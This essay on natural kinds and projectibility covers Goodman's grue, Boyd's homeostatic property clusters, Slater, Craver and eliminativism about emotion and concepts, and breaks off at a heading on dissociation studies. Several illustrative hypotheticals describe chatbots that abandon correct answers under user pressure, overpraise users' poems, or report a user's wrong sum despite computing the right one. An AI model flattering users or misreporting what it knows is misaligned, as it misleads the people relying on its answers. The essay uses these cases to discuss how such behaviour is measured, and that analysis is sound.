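# Natural kinds and reliable extrapolation in psychological categories, from human memory to AI sycophancy

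## What lets a psychological category support inference to new cases

Psychologists sort people's actions and experiences into categories such as memory, emotion and deception. People who test AI systems have added sycophancy, in which a model excessively agrees with or flatters its user. The main use of such categories is to help researchers draw conclusions about unstudied members from the few they have studied. Philosophers of science call a category *projectible* for a given property when observing that property in some members is good evidence that other members have it. They call a category a *natural kind* when it supports many such inferences because of how the world is organised, rather than how people chose to sort it. Chemical elements are the standard example. Whether any psychological category comes close to them is a long-standing dispute with practical consequences.

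A psychologist who finds that people recall more words from a list after a night's sleep might conclude that sleep improves memory, including a pianist's memory for a fingering. An engineer who trains a language model until it no longer lies in three test scenarios might conclude that it has stopped deceiving people. A tester who notices that a chatbot abandons correct answers when users object might wonder whether it will also overpraise their poems. Each inference relies on a single word, such as "memory", "deception" or "sycophancy", that applies to both the cases already seen and the new ones. But a shared word isn't enough to justify an inference, and some shared words support none.

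The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the point by contrasting "dog" with "round and green things". A vet who has located the liver in ten dogs knows roughly where to look in the eleventh. Round and green things include Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls, which have nothing in common except being round and green. If someone cuts open ten of them and finds apple flesh in nine, the result reflects which ones were within reach and is a poor guide to the rest. "Round and green" is, if anything, easier to apply than "dog", so a researcher cannot make a category projectible just by defining it more sharply.

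### Goodman's grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 that the obvious rule for extrapolating, which is to expect whatever held throughout a sample to hold outside it, can fail. His counterexample used an invented word, *grue*. *Induction With and Without Natural Properties* (Thorn and Schurz, 2024) defines an object as grue if and only if it is either green and examined before time t, or blue and not examined before t.

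Let t be the start of 2050, the year that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* uses. Suppose every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green. Someone examined each of those stones before 2050, so each satisfies the first half of the definition, and each is grue. The record of green emeralds and the record of grue emeralds therefore cover exactly the same stones, without an exception in either. Now take an emerald that a miner will first dig up in 2051. Apply the rule to "green" and the stone will be green. Apply it to "grue" and the stone will be grue, which it can only be under the second half of the definition, since nobody examined it before 2050. So it will be blue. The same sample and the same rule have produced two predictions that cannot both be true. (No stone changes colour in this story. The definition merely puts early green stones and late blue ones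 under one word.)

Most people's first reply to Goodman is to ban words whose definitions mention a date. His critics tried versions of this. Thorn and Schurz describe one that Rudolf Carnap proposed and Richard Swinburne defended, which favours predicates (words or phrases true of some things and false of others) that a person can apply without knowing a thing's relation to a particular time, place or object. This rules out too much, because a demographer can draw a random sample from a group and estimate how many of its members were born in France, although "born in France" mentions a place. Swinburne's own rule was weaker, and gave the preferred predicates priority only in cases of conflict. But anyone can construct a grue-like rival to "born in France", and his rule doesn't determine which of the two to prefer.

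Banning predicates that mention dates or places also rules out too little. Suppose we describe each thing in the sample in such detail that nothing else fits the description, join the descriptions with "or", and add "or is made of cheese". The resulting predicate mentions no date or place, and everything in the sample satisfies it. If we project it to new cases, we should expect nearly everything outside the sample to be made of cheese.

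A better diagnosis is based on how the property depends on the sampling. In 1975 Frank Jackson proposed checking whether each sampled object would still have had the property if it had not been sampled, a test that Peter Godfrey-Smith and others later refined. A green emerald left in the rock would still be green, but it would not be grue, because an unexamined stone has to be blue to count as grue. Thorn and Schurz are sympathetic to this test as a necessary condition but deny that it is sufficient, since the stitched-together cheese predicate can pass it.

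The condition is useful in psychology, where being studied often changes what people do. If volunteers tell the truth because a researcher is watching, "honest" behaves in that sample a little like "grue", since it holds of the people observed because someone observed them. The projection to unobserved people fails even though "honest" is an ordinary word. That is one reason to follow Thorn and Schurz in calling a predicate projectible *in a given situation*, instead of classifying predicates once and for all as projectible or not. Sober objects to Goodman's own division on different grounds. He recasts the puzzle in terms of probabilities and rejects Goodman's premise that instances confirm lawlike generalisations but not accidental ones.

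### Mill, Quine and the appeal to kinds

Goodman's answer to his riddle was that "green" is better *entrenched* than "grue", meaning that people have used it more, and with success. This describes the difference but does little to explain why the success should continue. Another answer is that some groupings follow real divisions in the things themselves.

John Stuart Mill defended such groupings in the nineteenth century under the name of real kinds. He observed that white things share a genuine property but do not form a real kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) extends the example to negatively charged things and things with a mass of one kilogram. Someone who knows only that an object has a mass of one kilogram can say very little else about it. Classifications based on real kinds, in Mill's words, "do not depend upon an arbitrary choice of the naturalist".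 Slater and Borghini's *Lessons from the Scientific Butchery* quotes Ernest Nagel's later remark that calling something water implicitly asserts that several properties go together, including a freezing point, a boiling point and a readiness to react with certain substances.

Willard Van Orman Quine applied this idea to Goodman's riddle in 1969. He proposed that projectible predicates are the ones that pick out kinds, and that things of a kind are similar to one another. He used the same proposal to address a second puzzle. A red fire engine is neither black nor a raven, so it is an instance of "all non-black things are non-ravens", which is logically equivalent to "all ravens are black". The fire engine therefore seems, oddly, to be evidence about ravens. Quine's account avoids this result because "non-raven" does not name a kind.

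The account now depends on similarity, which Quine admitted he could say little to define. Quine (1969) points out that counting the sets two things both belong to cannot measure how alike they are, because any two things are joint members of any number of sets. Counting shared properties would work only if "property" already meant something that significantly similar things share, which would make the definition circular. He turned instead to history, arguing that natural selection gave people a sense of similarity good enough for getting by. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he describes standards of similarity moving away from this animal sense and towards ones that scientific theory supplies. In chemistry, this change is complete enough that the standard can be stated explicitly. Molecules match if they contain atoms of the same elements in the same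 arrangement.

Slater and Borghini see a dilemma in Quine's proposal. If natural kinds are whatever projectible predicates pick out, then kinds cannot explain why some predicates are projectible. If kinds are something more, somebody has to say what. The objection is fair, but it is less serious in chemistry than in psychology. Chemists can describe the structure that members of a kind share without mentioning induction, while psychologists have no agreed equivalent of "atoms of the same elements in the same arrangement". In *Induction and Natural Kinds Revisited*, Sankey returns to his earlier use of kinds to address the older problem of induction, that defending induction by its past reliability is circular. A psychologist who wants to know whether findings about one sort of memory carry over to another does not need to solve that problem, because she already relies on induction and needs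 to know which inductions to make.

### Random samples and shared structure

In his 2011 chapter "Induction, Samples, and Kinds", Godfrey-Smith distinguishes two grounds that people can rely on to extrapolate successfully. They may have drawn a random sample from a defined pool, or they may know that the things in question belong to a kind whose members share whatever produces the property being extrapolated. People arguing about psychological categories often switch from one ground to the other, so it helps to examine each separately.

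A company might have a log of 50,000 prompts that users typed to its chatbot in March. A tester draws 100 of them at random, runs them through the model, and judges 30 of the replies sycophantic, so she estimates a rate of 30% for the whole pool. The standard error of that estimate is the square root of 0.3 × 0.7 / 100, or about 0.046. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from roughly 21% to 39%. If she repeated the procedure many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the pool's true rate. With 400 prompts and the same proportion, the interval would be half as wide. The size of the pool hardly affects the width as long as the pool is much larger than the sample.

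The interval depends on the number of prompts, the number of replies she counted, and the fact that she drew the prompts at random, but not on what sycophancy is. It would be just as valid if she had counted replies with more than three commas, or replies that are either sycophantic or mention Belgium. Random sampling also works for a category such as round and green things, provided there is a collection to sample from.

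The interval applies only to the March pool. It does not cover April's prompts, another company's model, or prompts from doctors if no doctors used the service in March. The tester may well expect April to look like March, but she needs a reason beyond the calculation. Sampling 10,000 prompts and finding the same proportion would narrow her interval to about 29% to 31%, but it would not give her that reason.

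In *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903), Charles Sanders Peirce defined random selection as a method that in the long run would take every object in a collection as often as every other. He held that it gives the most certain sort of induction, but is possible only when the collection is enumerable. The prompts in a log are enumerable, but it is hard to see how anyone could draw at random from all the prompts that people might one day write, or from all the occasions on which one person might deceive another.

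Thorn and Schurz add a second requirement, domain stability, which means that the objects' own properties must not depend on which objects are sampled. If being picked turned objects green, a random sample of them would mislead as badly as a biased one. When both conditions hold, Thorn and Schurz allow even highly artificial properties to be projected, though they think natural properties have an advantage when the sample is small.

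Suppose a chemist melts one piece of pure copper at ordinary pressure and measures its melting point as about 1,085 °C. She can now expect every other piece of pure copper to melt at that temperature, including copper that nobody has mined. One piece is enough, even though she did not choose it at random, because she knows that melting point depends on how the atoms are built and held together, and that pure samples of copper do not differ in this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains conductivity in a similar way. A copper atom has a single outer electron that does not stay attached to it, and in the solid metal these electrons form a cloud that carries current. Given that structure, very few trials are needed to generalise safely that all pure copper conducts electricity.

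The same confidence leads to errors when the background knowledge is wrong. People long thought jade was one mineral, but the word covers two, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A jeweller who tested a single piece and generalized the result to all jade would be wrong about the other mineral, and testing a thousand more pieces from the same mine would only make her more confident in the mistake. She would have found both minerals by testing a random sample of jade from every origin.

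Psychological research tends to need both grounds. An experimenter recruits a sample of people, seldom at random, measures how well they remember a list, and draws a conclusion about memory. Statistics can at best support generalizing from those people to the pool they came from, and from those lists to similar lists. To extend the conclusion to memory in general, she needs, like the chemist, some reason to think that the unseen cases share what produced the result.

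### Which property, and how far

A category can be projectible for some properties and not others, so a claim that it supports inference to new cases needs to specify which properties. Copper is projectible for melting point, but a chemist who has seen only copper wire should not expect the next piece to be long and thin. Diamond and graphite are both carbon, so a chemist can infer a good deal from one to the other about how the atoms combine with those of other elements, but graphite is much softer than diamond. Biologists group some fungi, worms and bacteria together because they all consume dead organic matter. That grouping helps predict what will happen to a fallen leaf, but not the anatomy of the organisms in the group.

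The reliability of an inference to new cases depends as much on the range of cases as on the property being projected. Even a category that people invented, such as marriage, can support inferences beyond its own definition. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, unmarried men in many societies differ from married men in life expectancy, political views and rates of imprisonment. A demographer can project these differences within a society where she has seen them hold, but she has much less reason to project them to a society where marriage involves different duties.

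A complete claim about extrapolation specifies the category, the property being projected, the cases already observed, and the new cases. For example, if a chatbot abandons correct answers under pressure in English, one might infer that it will do the same in French, that it will also overpraise poems, or that training that stops it from giving way will also stop the overpraise. The third inference can be false even if the second is true, because two behaviours can occur together without having the same cause. Although all three inferences are about sycophancy, evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

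Projectibility therefore comes in degrees. In *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, Valero holds that a kind's naturalness is nothing more than its projectibility. Most theories of natural kinds treat projectibility as necessary but also require something else, usually an account of what in the world makes a kind projectible.

### Everyday words, constructs and mechanisms

Most of the main topics in a psychology textbook, such as memory, attention and emotion, are *vernacular categories*, which researchers took from everyday language. To study such a category, a researcher usually treats it as a *construct*, an unobserved attribute that a test is meant to measure. She then chooses an *operationalisation*, a concrete procedure for deciding whether the behaviour has occurred or how much of it there is, such as counting how many of twenty words a person can repeat after half an hour. Ideally,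 there is also an underlying *mechanism*, the parts and processes whose organised activity produces the behaviour.

Defining a category and measuring it can go wrong separately. Researchers disagree about which behaviours count as sycophancy, so two teams may both publish a "sycophancy rate" but count different things. One may count how often a model abandons a correct answer, and the other how often it praises a weak essay. Their rates may measure different behaviours even if both teams measure carefully.

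For a psychological construct to have any content, it must have properties that its test does not measure, so that somebody could discover the test to be a bad one. If intelligence is defined as whatever an IQ test measures, the test cannot fail to measure it. The Encyclopedia reports the standard complaint that this definition is circular and leaves the construct empty. As with round and green things, the category then supports no further inference. If high scorers have only a high score in common, we can't infer anything else about a new high scorer. The Encyclopedia therefore treats the search for valid constructs and the search for natural kinds as one pursuit.

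A single everyday word can cover several mechanisms, largely because speakers group behaviour by what it does, which is easier to see than what produces it. "Knife" covers sharp stones, broken glass and steel blades because all of them cut, and "predator" covers jaguars, storks and rattlesnakes because all of them hunt. The people who first needed a word for remembering wanted to say who could be relied on to know what happened yesterday or how to mend a net, whether or not the two abilities had the same source. Several philosophers now suspect that the sources differ. One proposal is that "memory" is not a natural kind, while episodic memory (for events in one's own past) and semantic memory (for facts) may each be one. Others deny that emotion is a natural kind but allow that fear may be one. Brain anatomy cannot quickly settle such disputes, because different neural structures can carry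 out the same psychological function and a single brain region can take part in many functions.

Philosophers disagree about whether a psychological category can be a natural kind if different mechanisms realise it. Humans, squids and snakes can plausibly all feel pain, though their nervous systems are very different. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, some philosophers conclude that pain is just a list of unlike states. Others reply that psychologists explain a great deal by appeal to pain, and that this explanatory role may make a category a natural kind, whatever realises it. The disagreement looks less stark when we consider which property is being inferred. Properties that follow from pain's function should carry over between species, so an observer who knows that a squid is in pain can expect it to avoid the source. Properties that depend on the mechanism may not carry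 over, so a drug that relieves pain in humans by acting on a particular receptor may do nothing for an animal that lacks the receptor. A similar idea underlies the account of kinds as homeostatic property clusters, which are sets of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together.

Two chatbots might accept a user's mistaken sum for different reasons. One cannot do the arithmetic and relies on the user's answer, while the other works out the right answer internally but still reports the user's figure. A test that measures agreement with wrong answers would give both the same score. Training in arithmetic might well fix the first model's error, but there is no reason to expect it to help with the second's.

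## Philosophical accounts of natural kinds and the case for dropping mixed categories

The two chatbots make the same error for different reasons. Whether their errors can still form a natural kind depends on how we define one. Some philosophers require every member to have the same inner structure, while others accept any set of properties that reliably occur together. The definition matters in practice to psychologists because some philosophers have argued that neither "emotion" nor "concept" names a natural kind and that psychology should stop using both words.

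### Essentialism

Essentialists set the strictest test for a natural kind, which is that all its members, and nothing else, share a property or structure called the kind's essence. The essence must be intrinsic, meaning that a thing has it independently of its relations to anything else, and it must cause and explain the other properties that the members share. For example, all hydrogen atoms, and no others, have a single proton in the nucleus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces hydrogen's other properties to the structure of its atoms, which determines the bonds they can form and thereby makes the gas colourless, odourless and easy to burn.

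Essentialists also require sharp boundaries. If one element shaded gradually into the next, chemists would have to choose where hydrogen stopped, and the division would be partly their own work. They don't have to choose, because no atom has one and a half protons. A scientist who finds an essence can generalise from very little evidence, as the chemist did from one piece of copper.

Few categories pass this test, and even chemistry has awkward cases. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 have the same number of protons but differ in neutron number and radioactivity, so they belong together if chemists sort atoms by nuclear charge but not if they sort by mass. A glass of water contains ions such as OH⁻ and H₃O⁺ as well as H₂O molecules, and its familiar properties depend on how all of these interact. Biological species fail the test altogether, because their members vary and mutation can remove any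 trait they all happen to share.

Pöyhönen (2015), in *Memory as a cognitive kind*, gives two reasons why mental capacities fare no better. Brains differ from person to person and change with experience, so no two people have exactly the same structure behind a capacity. Many capacities also depend on the surroundings in which people use them, so even a full description of the brain would leave out part of the explanation. Some essentialists accept the consequence and confine natural kinds to physics and perhaps chemistry. That position is consistent but of little use to a psychologist, because it puts fear on a level with an arbitrary category such as "whatever people feel on Tuesdays", even though findings about fear generalize to new cases much better.

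### Boyd's property clusters

From the late 1980s, the American philosopher Richard Boyd developed an account of natural kinds that allows for exceptions. He proposed that many natural kinds are homeostatic property clusters, and biological species were among his main examples.

Most tigers have stripes, four legs and sharp teeth, and live alone. A tiger can lack any one of these traits and still be a tiger, so none of them is essential. But they occur together far more often than chance would explain, which makes them a cluster.

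Boyd also requires a mechanism that brings the properties together, because a cluster alone might be a coincidence. Wild tigers, for example, exchange genes almost exclusively with one another. They face similar selective pressures, and the way embryos develop limits how much a cub can differ from its parents. Boyd called such mechanisms homeostatic by analogy with the processes that keep a body's temperature steady. In some kinds the clustered properties help maintain one another, and in others a separate process produces them all.

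The mechanism justifies extrapolation. An unstudied tiger comes from the same process that gave the studied ones their stripes and teeth, so a zoologist has reason to expect it to have them too. Boyd also wanted the cluster to contain many properties that matter to the science concerned. He described kinds as natural relative to a discipline's purposes, but insisted that the discipline's categories must fit the causal structure of the world to support successful inferences.

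Psychologists can work with such a test because it allows vague boundaries, marginal members, and properties that depend on a person's surroundings. *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?* (2011) applies a version of it to mental illness, treating disorders as fuzzy sets whose typical features come from networks of causes that reinforce one another. In depression, for instance, poor sleep might lower a person's mood, which might then make it harder to sleep.

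Richard Samuels and Michael Ferreira wrote in 2010 that philosophers of science had come as close to a consensus on this account as philosophers ever do. Magnus, in *NK≠HPC*, quotes them and argues that the popular version differs from Boyd's own. Earlier, in *On Boyd* (1991), Hacking had called the cluster theory the best recent contribution to the subject but resisted extending natural kinds to what he called human kinds.

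### Stable clusters without a required mechanism

Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, keeps Boyd's clusters but drops the requirement of a mechanism. He first argues that a mechanism does not guarantee the stability that induction needs. The thermostat in his guest room holds the temperature steady only while it has power, so if the wiring is unreliable, his guests will be cold however good the thermostat is. Slater imagines building a robot to switch it back on after each failure, but then something has to keep the robot running. The thermostat alone therefore doesn't explain why the room stays warm.

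Slater's second argument is that a cluster can be stable without a mechanism holding it together. Two species of fruit fly, *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, look almost exactly alike but do not interbreed, so gene exchange between them cannot be keeping them similar. Other philosophers point to the flies' common ancestry and similar environments. Slater replies that "homeostasis" is the wrong word when similarity lasts because nothing has disturbed it.

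He instead requires *cliquish stability*, which he explains with a group of friends called Peg, Quinn, Ralph, Sarah and Tim. Anyone who sees Peg, Quinn and Ralph at the mall can infer that Sarah and Tim are probably there too, even if all five leave ten minutes later. Properties can likewise occur together reliably without lasting long in any individual. A panic attack usually passes within the hour, but while it lasts, a doctor who learns that the patient has a pounding heart and can't catch her breath has good reason to ask whether she is also afraid of dying.

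Slater states the idea more exactly for a cluster of five properties, P, Q, R, S and T. Write [F] for having a good many of the five, and [F₁], [F₂] and so on for having smaller groups of them, such as P, Q and R. The cluster is cliquishly stable if, for any individual x and for many of these smaller groups,

[F₁]x ⇒ [F]x, [F₂]x ⇒ [F]x, and so on,

where the arrow means "makes probable", and if these relations would still hold had circumstances been different. The alternative circumstances have to be consistent with the laws of nature and with the relations themselves. They also have to be relevant to the enquiry at hand.

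That last restriction matters, as Slater shows with an example from the philosopher Marc Lange. Anthropologists have held that people of entirely Native American descent have blood type O or A, because they descend from a small band that happened to lack the gene variant for type B. A slightly warmer winter twelve thousand years ago might have changed who was in that band. An emergency doctor can ignore this possibility, because she only needs the generalisation to hold whether the ambulance comes early or late. Someone studying human evolution may not be able to ignore it. Slater accepts that a cluster can therefore be a natural kind for one field of enquiry and not for another.

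This version suits the early stages of research, when psychologists know that some behaviours go together but not why. Without knowing why, they have trouble predicting what will happen when conditions change. In Pöyhönen's example, a researcher who knows the neural mechanisms of spatial memory can work out how damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, would affect people's ability to find their way. A list of abilities that have so far gone together would not be enough to predict which ones the damage will spare. Slater agrees that scientists often find out whether a cluster is stable by looking for mechanisms, and denies only that a kind must have one.

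### Common descent and causal networks

The philosopher Ruth Millikan explains some kinds by their history. Members of a *historical kind* resemble one another because they were copied from each other or from the same original, or because they took shape in the same continuing circumstances. For example, two copies of a paperback from the same printing may have the same misprint on page 40. No law of nature connects the misprint with the plot, but a reader who finds it in one copy can expect it in the other. Copying meets Millikan's requirement, quoted by Slater, that a kind's properties be "correlated for a good reason".

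Members of a historical kind must share a real historical connection, but they need no essence and no special law that covers them. If someone who had never seen the paperback typed out the same text by coincidence, the result would not belong to the kind, and nobody could infer anything about its page 40 from the other copies. The inferences are also only as reliable as the copying. Slater points out that reproduction is inexact enough to let species evolve, so a biologist cannot use it to explain why traits persist and ignore it when they change. Serpico and Guala (2025), in *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems*, make time central in a different way, distinguishing kinds by the paths that individuals follow as they develop or evolve. They contrast this with accounts that add a historical essence to a cluster.

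Khalidi (2023) gives a more permissive account in *Cognitive Kinds*, describing kinds as "nodes in causal networks". A node is a property or group of properties with systematic causal connections to others. Bilingualism might be one, if growing up with two languages regularly produces it and it regularly affects how quickly people find words. The book gives two reasons for not requiring a mechanism of Boyd's sort. A common function or set of relations can unite some properties without anything that deserves to be called a mechanism, and independent causes can repeatedly produce the same properties without any process that keeps them in balance.

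Khalidi also drops the essentialist demand that a kind's properties be intrinsic or microscopic, so a psychological kind need not coincide with any one structure in the brain. He still requires that a kind reflect causal connections, and he thinks people's interests select which connections they study but do not ordinarily change them.

The two chatbots' errors could form a single kind on any of these accounts except essentialism, but the evidence needed would differ. Slater would look for other behaviours that reliably accompany accepting a wrong sum, in both models and under varied conditions. Boyd would also require a common mechanism that explains why those behaviours occur together. Millikan would ask whether both models had picked up the habit from the same source. Khalidi would require the errors to have systematic causes and effects.

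### Lumping and splitting

Boyd's account relies so heavily on mechanisms that it needs an objective way to tell when two cases share one. Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argues that human convention always partly determines whether they do.

A mechanical watch and a quartz watch both contain something that oscillates, something that counts the oscillations and something that displays the count, so at that level of description they have the same mechanism. Described in slightly more detail, one has a balance wheel and spring and the other has a crystal and battery, so their mechanisms differ. Two people could agree on every fact about the watches and still disagree about whether they belong to one kind or two.

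Craver argues that convention enters at three points when kinds are defined by their mechanisms. The first is choosing which mechanism defines a kind, since a watch owes its properties to the factory that made it as well as to the works inside. The second is deciding whether two mechanisms are of the same type, which depends on the level of description. The third is deciding where a particular mechanism ends. For example, a person who winds a mechanical watch every morning could count as part of the mechanism that keeps it going or as part of its surroundings.

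In a passage that Slater quotes, Craver adds that settling the second matter by appeal to kinds leads to a regress. If two things belong to the same kind because they have the same kind of mechanism, we must still explain what makes the mechanisms the same kind. If we say that a further kind of mechanism explains them both, the same question arises about that mechanism. If we say that they contain the same kinds of parts in the same arrangement, we must sort the parts into kinds. Slater considers whether the regress might stop at something with an essence, such as a chemical element. He allows that it might in some cases, but sees no reason to expect this throughout biology, where the parts of a mechanism tend to be as varied as the organisms that contain them.

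This problem is more serious for some subjects than for others. Pöyhönen observes that a metal's structure has fairly clear boundaries, because few causal connections cross them. Evolution has tended to produce messier minds, which reuse old parts for new purposes and rely on features of the environment. Researchers have to say what they want to explain before they can say which causes belong to the mechanism. De Canson is less worried, and argues in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* that the standard objections to Boyd's account should not stop philosophers from applying it to diseases.

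In the earlier paper *Dissociable realization and kind splitting*, Craver (2004) writes that neuroscientists generally assume they must split a supposed kind if every instance of it depends on two or more distinct underlying systems. He argues that this inference has limits, using a division within human memory as one example. Many cars have two separate hydraulic circuits for the brakes, and either can fail while the other works. A mechanic who discovers this has learned something important about brakes, but the discovery doesn't show that braking systems don't exist.

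The watch example suggests that the choice between lumping and splitting need not be arbitrary, because it can depend on what a person needs to predict. Someone who lumps the watches together can correctly predict that either will run fast if its oscillator speeds up, and someone who splits them can correctly predict which one will stop when the battery runs out.

### The argument for dropping a term

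Philosophers who want psychology to abandon a category, known as eliminativists, usually rely on an argument of this form:

1. Psychology should keep a category only if it supports many inductions, from members that researchers have studied to members that they have not.
2. A category supports many inductions only if a common mechanism produces the properties that its members share.
3. The members of this category have no such mechanism in common.
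4. Psychology should therefore drop the category, and the term that goes with it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to keep the term has to reject at least one of them.

Paul Griffiths applied the argument to emotion in his 1997 book *What Emotions Really Are*. He divided what people call emotions into quite different groups. Some are fast, largely automatic responses, such as a flash of fear with its facial expression and racing heart. Others, such as guilt and jealousy, are slower and involve more thought. He also described behaviour that people learn from their culture but treat as something that overcomes them. If these groups have different causes, a discovery about the facial expression of fear is poor evidence about guilt. Griffiths concluded that the general term "emotion" should be "eliminated from our psychological vocabulary", although "fear" might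 survive. Lisa Feldman Barrett goes further and doubts that even fear and anger are natural kinds, partly because the supposed measures of each agree poorly with one another.

In *Doing Without Concepts* (2009), Edouard Machery criticises the psychologist's idea of a concept, the stored knowledge that people use to classify things and reason about them. Researchers had offered three main accounts of this knowledge. A *prototype* of dogs records the properties that dogs typically have, such as barking and having fur. *Exemplars* are memories of individual dogs, like the neighbour's spaniel. A *theory*, in this sense, is causal or explanatory knowledge, which allows someone to infer that a dog is still a dog after it has been shaved and can no longer bark.

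Psychologists had mostly treated these as competing answers to a single question. Machery argued that people have all three, that each is a natural kind, and that the three have too little in common to form a wider kind. If he is right, an experiment that shows how people learn prototypes is no reason to expect that they learn theories the same way, and calling both "concepts" encourages that mistake.

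### Charland and Weiskopf on what the members share

Louis Charland accepts Boyd's account of kinds but rejects the third premise for emotion. He holds that every emotion is a felt state in which a creature evaluates something, for instance as good or threatening. He also holds that some reliable generalisations cover all emotions, though he admits there are few. Griffiths replied that "felt evaluation" is so broad that a scientist would naturally look for distinct processes within it.

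Daniel Weiskopf defends concepts in a similar way. He agrees with Machery that prototypes, exemplars and theories are each natural kinds, but regards them as varieties of a larger one. People can combine all of them, as when they put together "wooden" and "spoon", and store all of them in long-term memory. He argues that people also acquire them through a common process of lining up the structures of different examples. Machery grants the points about combination and long-term memory, but replies that prototypes, exemplars and theories probably do different jobs when people combine them, and that different rules probably govern how people store and retrieve them. He thinks the learning processes are similar only when described very coarsely.

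Part of this disagreement is factual, because Machery's replies contain predictions about storage and retrieval that psychologists could test. For example, they could measure whether people forget individual dogs faster than they forget what dogs are typically like, and whether the same kinds of practice slow both kinds of forgetting. If the same rules governed all such knowledge, Machery's case would be much weaker.

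Even if the results all supported Machery, Weiskopf could accept them, because he never claimed that the varieties were alike in such detail. He could still argue that their shared storage in long-term memory is important, and Machery could reply that it isn't enough. No experiment on forgetting would settle that part of the dispute, which is about how much unity a kind requires.

Charland and Griffiths already agree that emotions have something in common and that they also differ in important ways. They disagree mainly about whether what emotions share is enough to make them a natural kind. New facts about whether guilt and fear involve a common process could change either philosopher's mind.

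### Taylor on indeterminate kinds

Taylor (2018), in *Emotions, Concepts and the Indeterminacy of Natural Kinds*, argues that Boyd's account cannot break these deadlocks. The account requires a "large" number of shared properties but doesn't specify how many, or how finely to describe the properties and mechanisms. Emotions therefore count as a kind on a generous reading but not on a strict one. Taylor doesn't take this to refute Boyd, since the account can still describe in general what natural kinds are like, even if it is poorly suited to deciding hard cases.

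He proposes looking at which predictions and explanations a category contributes to. In experiments on lambs by Désiré and colleagues, the general idea that emotions evaluate situations served as background, giving researchers a reason to expect emotional behaviour in non-human animals and so to run such studies. The predictions they tested were narrower. An animal that evaluates an event as sudden should startle, and its heart rate should rise. One that evaluates an event as new should turn to look, and its heart rate should vary. These predictions succeeded in a range of mammals, but the general category of emotion is too broad to yield either of them.

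Taylor finds the same pattern in Costello and Keane's 2000 computer model of how people interpret new combinations of words. The model assumes that prototypes, exemplars and theories can all take part. But to predict that people will understand "cactus fish" as a prickly fish, it needs the fact that cacti are typically prickly, which is the sort of information a prototype contains. For combinations with features that neither word suggests alone, the model uses exemplars.

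The broad categories therefore contribute something, though much less than the narrow ones. Taylor concludes that whether emotions or concepts are natural kinds is indeterminate rather than merely unknown. He thinks that success in prediction and explanation is part of what makes something a kind, and that the success in these cases is neither clear enough to qualify them nor poor enough to disqualify them. He rejects the objection that any predictive success should be enough, because a critic could just as easily demand more and nothing in psychological practice sets the threshold.

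His conclusion is plausible for the general question, but narrower questions can still have definite answers. An observer who knows only that a lamb is in some emotional state has reason to expect that it has evaluated its situation and is disposed to react. She can't tell from this whether to expect a startle or a turn of the head. Emotion can therefore be projectible for evaluation and a disposition to react, but not for the specific reaction, whether or not it is a natural kind.

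### Reliable inference without a natural kind

Several accounts of kinds conflict with the second premise, that many inductions require a common mechanism. Slater requires only that a cluster of properties be stable, and Khalidi allows independent causes to produce the same properties. Neither account by itself justifies keeping "emotion" or "concept", since someone would still have to find the stable cluster or the causal connections. But on either account, finding different mechanisms within a category is not enough to show that the category is useless.

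Pöyhönen goes further and questions whether useful categories have to be natural kinds at all. He thinks philosophers have expected theories of kinds to answer both an ontological question, what basic sorts of things exist, and an epistemological one, why some categories support reliable inference. Essentialists answer the ontological question, but their answer covers so few categories that it can't explain why psychologists ever succeed. Boyd's account explains successful inference rather well, but it lets in too much as an inventory of what exists, because any grouping that some causal process sustains may count, including markets and storms.

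Pöyhönen uses three ways of studying remembering to illustrate the problem. Neuroscientists look for processes inside one person's head. Other researchers study couples who prompt each other until one of them recalls the missing detail. A third group treats notebooks and archives as part of the system that remembers. Each group draws the boundary of remembering in a different place, but Pöyhönen holds that causal processes sustain all three categories and that all three help with prediction. In his view, asking which of them is the real natural kind adds little to what scientists need to know. They extrapolate to new cases by using knowledge of how a property comes about, and calling a category a natural kind adds nothing further.

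Critics could object that this leaves classification to convenience, and Pöyhönen concedes that something close to conventionalism threatens Boyd's account as a theory of what exists. Even so, some inferences can be better than others. A researcher can choose to count a couple as one remembering system, but she can still be wrong about whether the two recall more together than each would alone.

A category whose members lack a common mechanism can support one inference and mislead in another. Suppose that 100 patients at a clinic share a diagnosis that lumps together two conditions with different causes. Sixty have the first condition and 40 have the second. A drug helps 95% of people with the first and 10% of people with the second, so 57 + 4 = 61 patients improve. A doctor elsewhere reads that the drug helps 61% of people with the diagnosis. Only 20 of her own 100 patients have the first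 condition, so 19 + 8 = 27 improve. The 61% rate was measured correctly, but it depended on the first clinic's mix of conditions, which differed from hers.

Now suppose that 90% of people with either condition sleep badly. The rate of bad sleep will be about 90% in both clinics, and in any other clinic, whatever its mixture of the two conditions. The broad diagnosis is good enough for predicting bad sleep, as long as the rates within each condition stay the same from place to place. The second premise therefore looks too strong. A researcher needs either to know how the mixture changes or to have some reason to think that the property doesn't differ much between the things she has grouped together. A common mechanism is a good reason to think this, but a long record of both conditions in many clinics might also be enough.

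The first premise is partly a judgement about what scientific terms are for, and it leaves out one use that Taylor's lambs suggest. A broad category can direct researchers to promising questions even when the predictions they test rely on narrower categories. An eliminativist can answer that the broad term does more harm than good because it tempts people to apply findings about one variety to another. Researchers could test for that effect by checking how often published claims about "emotion" rest on studies of fear alone. If they find it, they could abandon the word, or keep it as the name of a field and require each result to specify the states in which it was observed.

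## Dissociation studies and whether memory is one kind

Much of what psychologists know about whether memory is one kind comes from people who have lost part of their memory. After some brain injuries, a patient forgets every conversation within minutes but still improves at new skills with practice. Psychologists call this a *dissociation*, a finding that one capacity changes while another stays the same. If two capacities can dissociate, a discovery about one may be poor evidence about the other, and "memory" may be a mixed category of the sort that eliminativists want to drop.

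### Single and double dissociations

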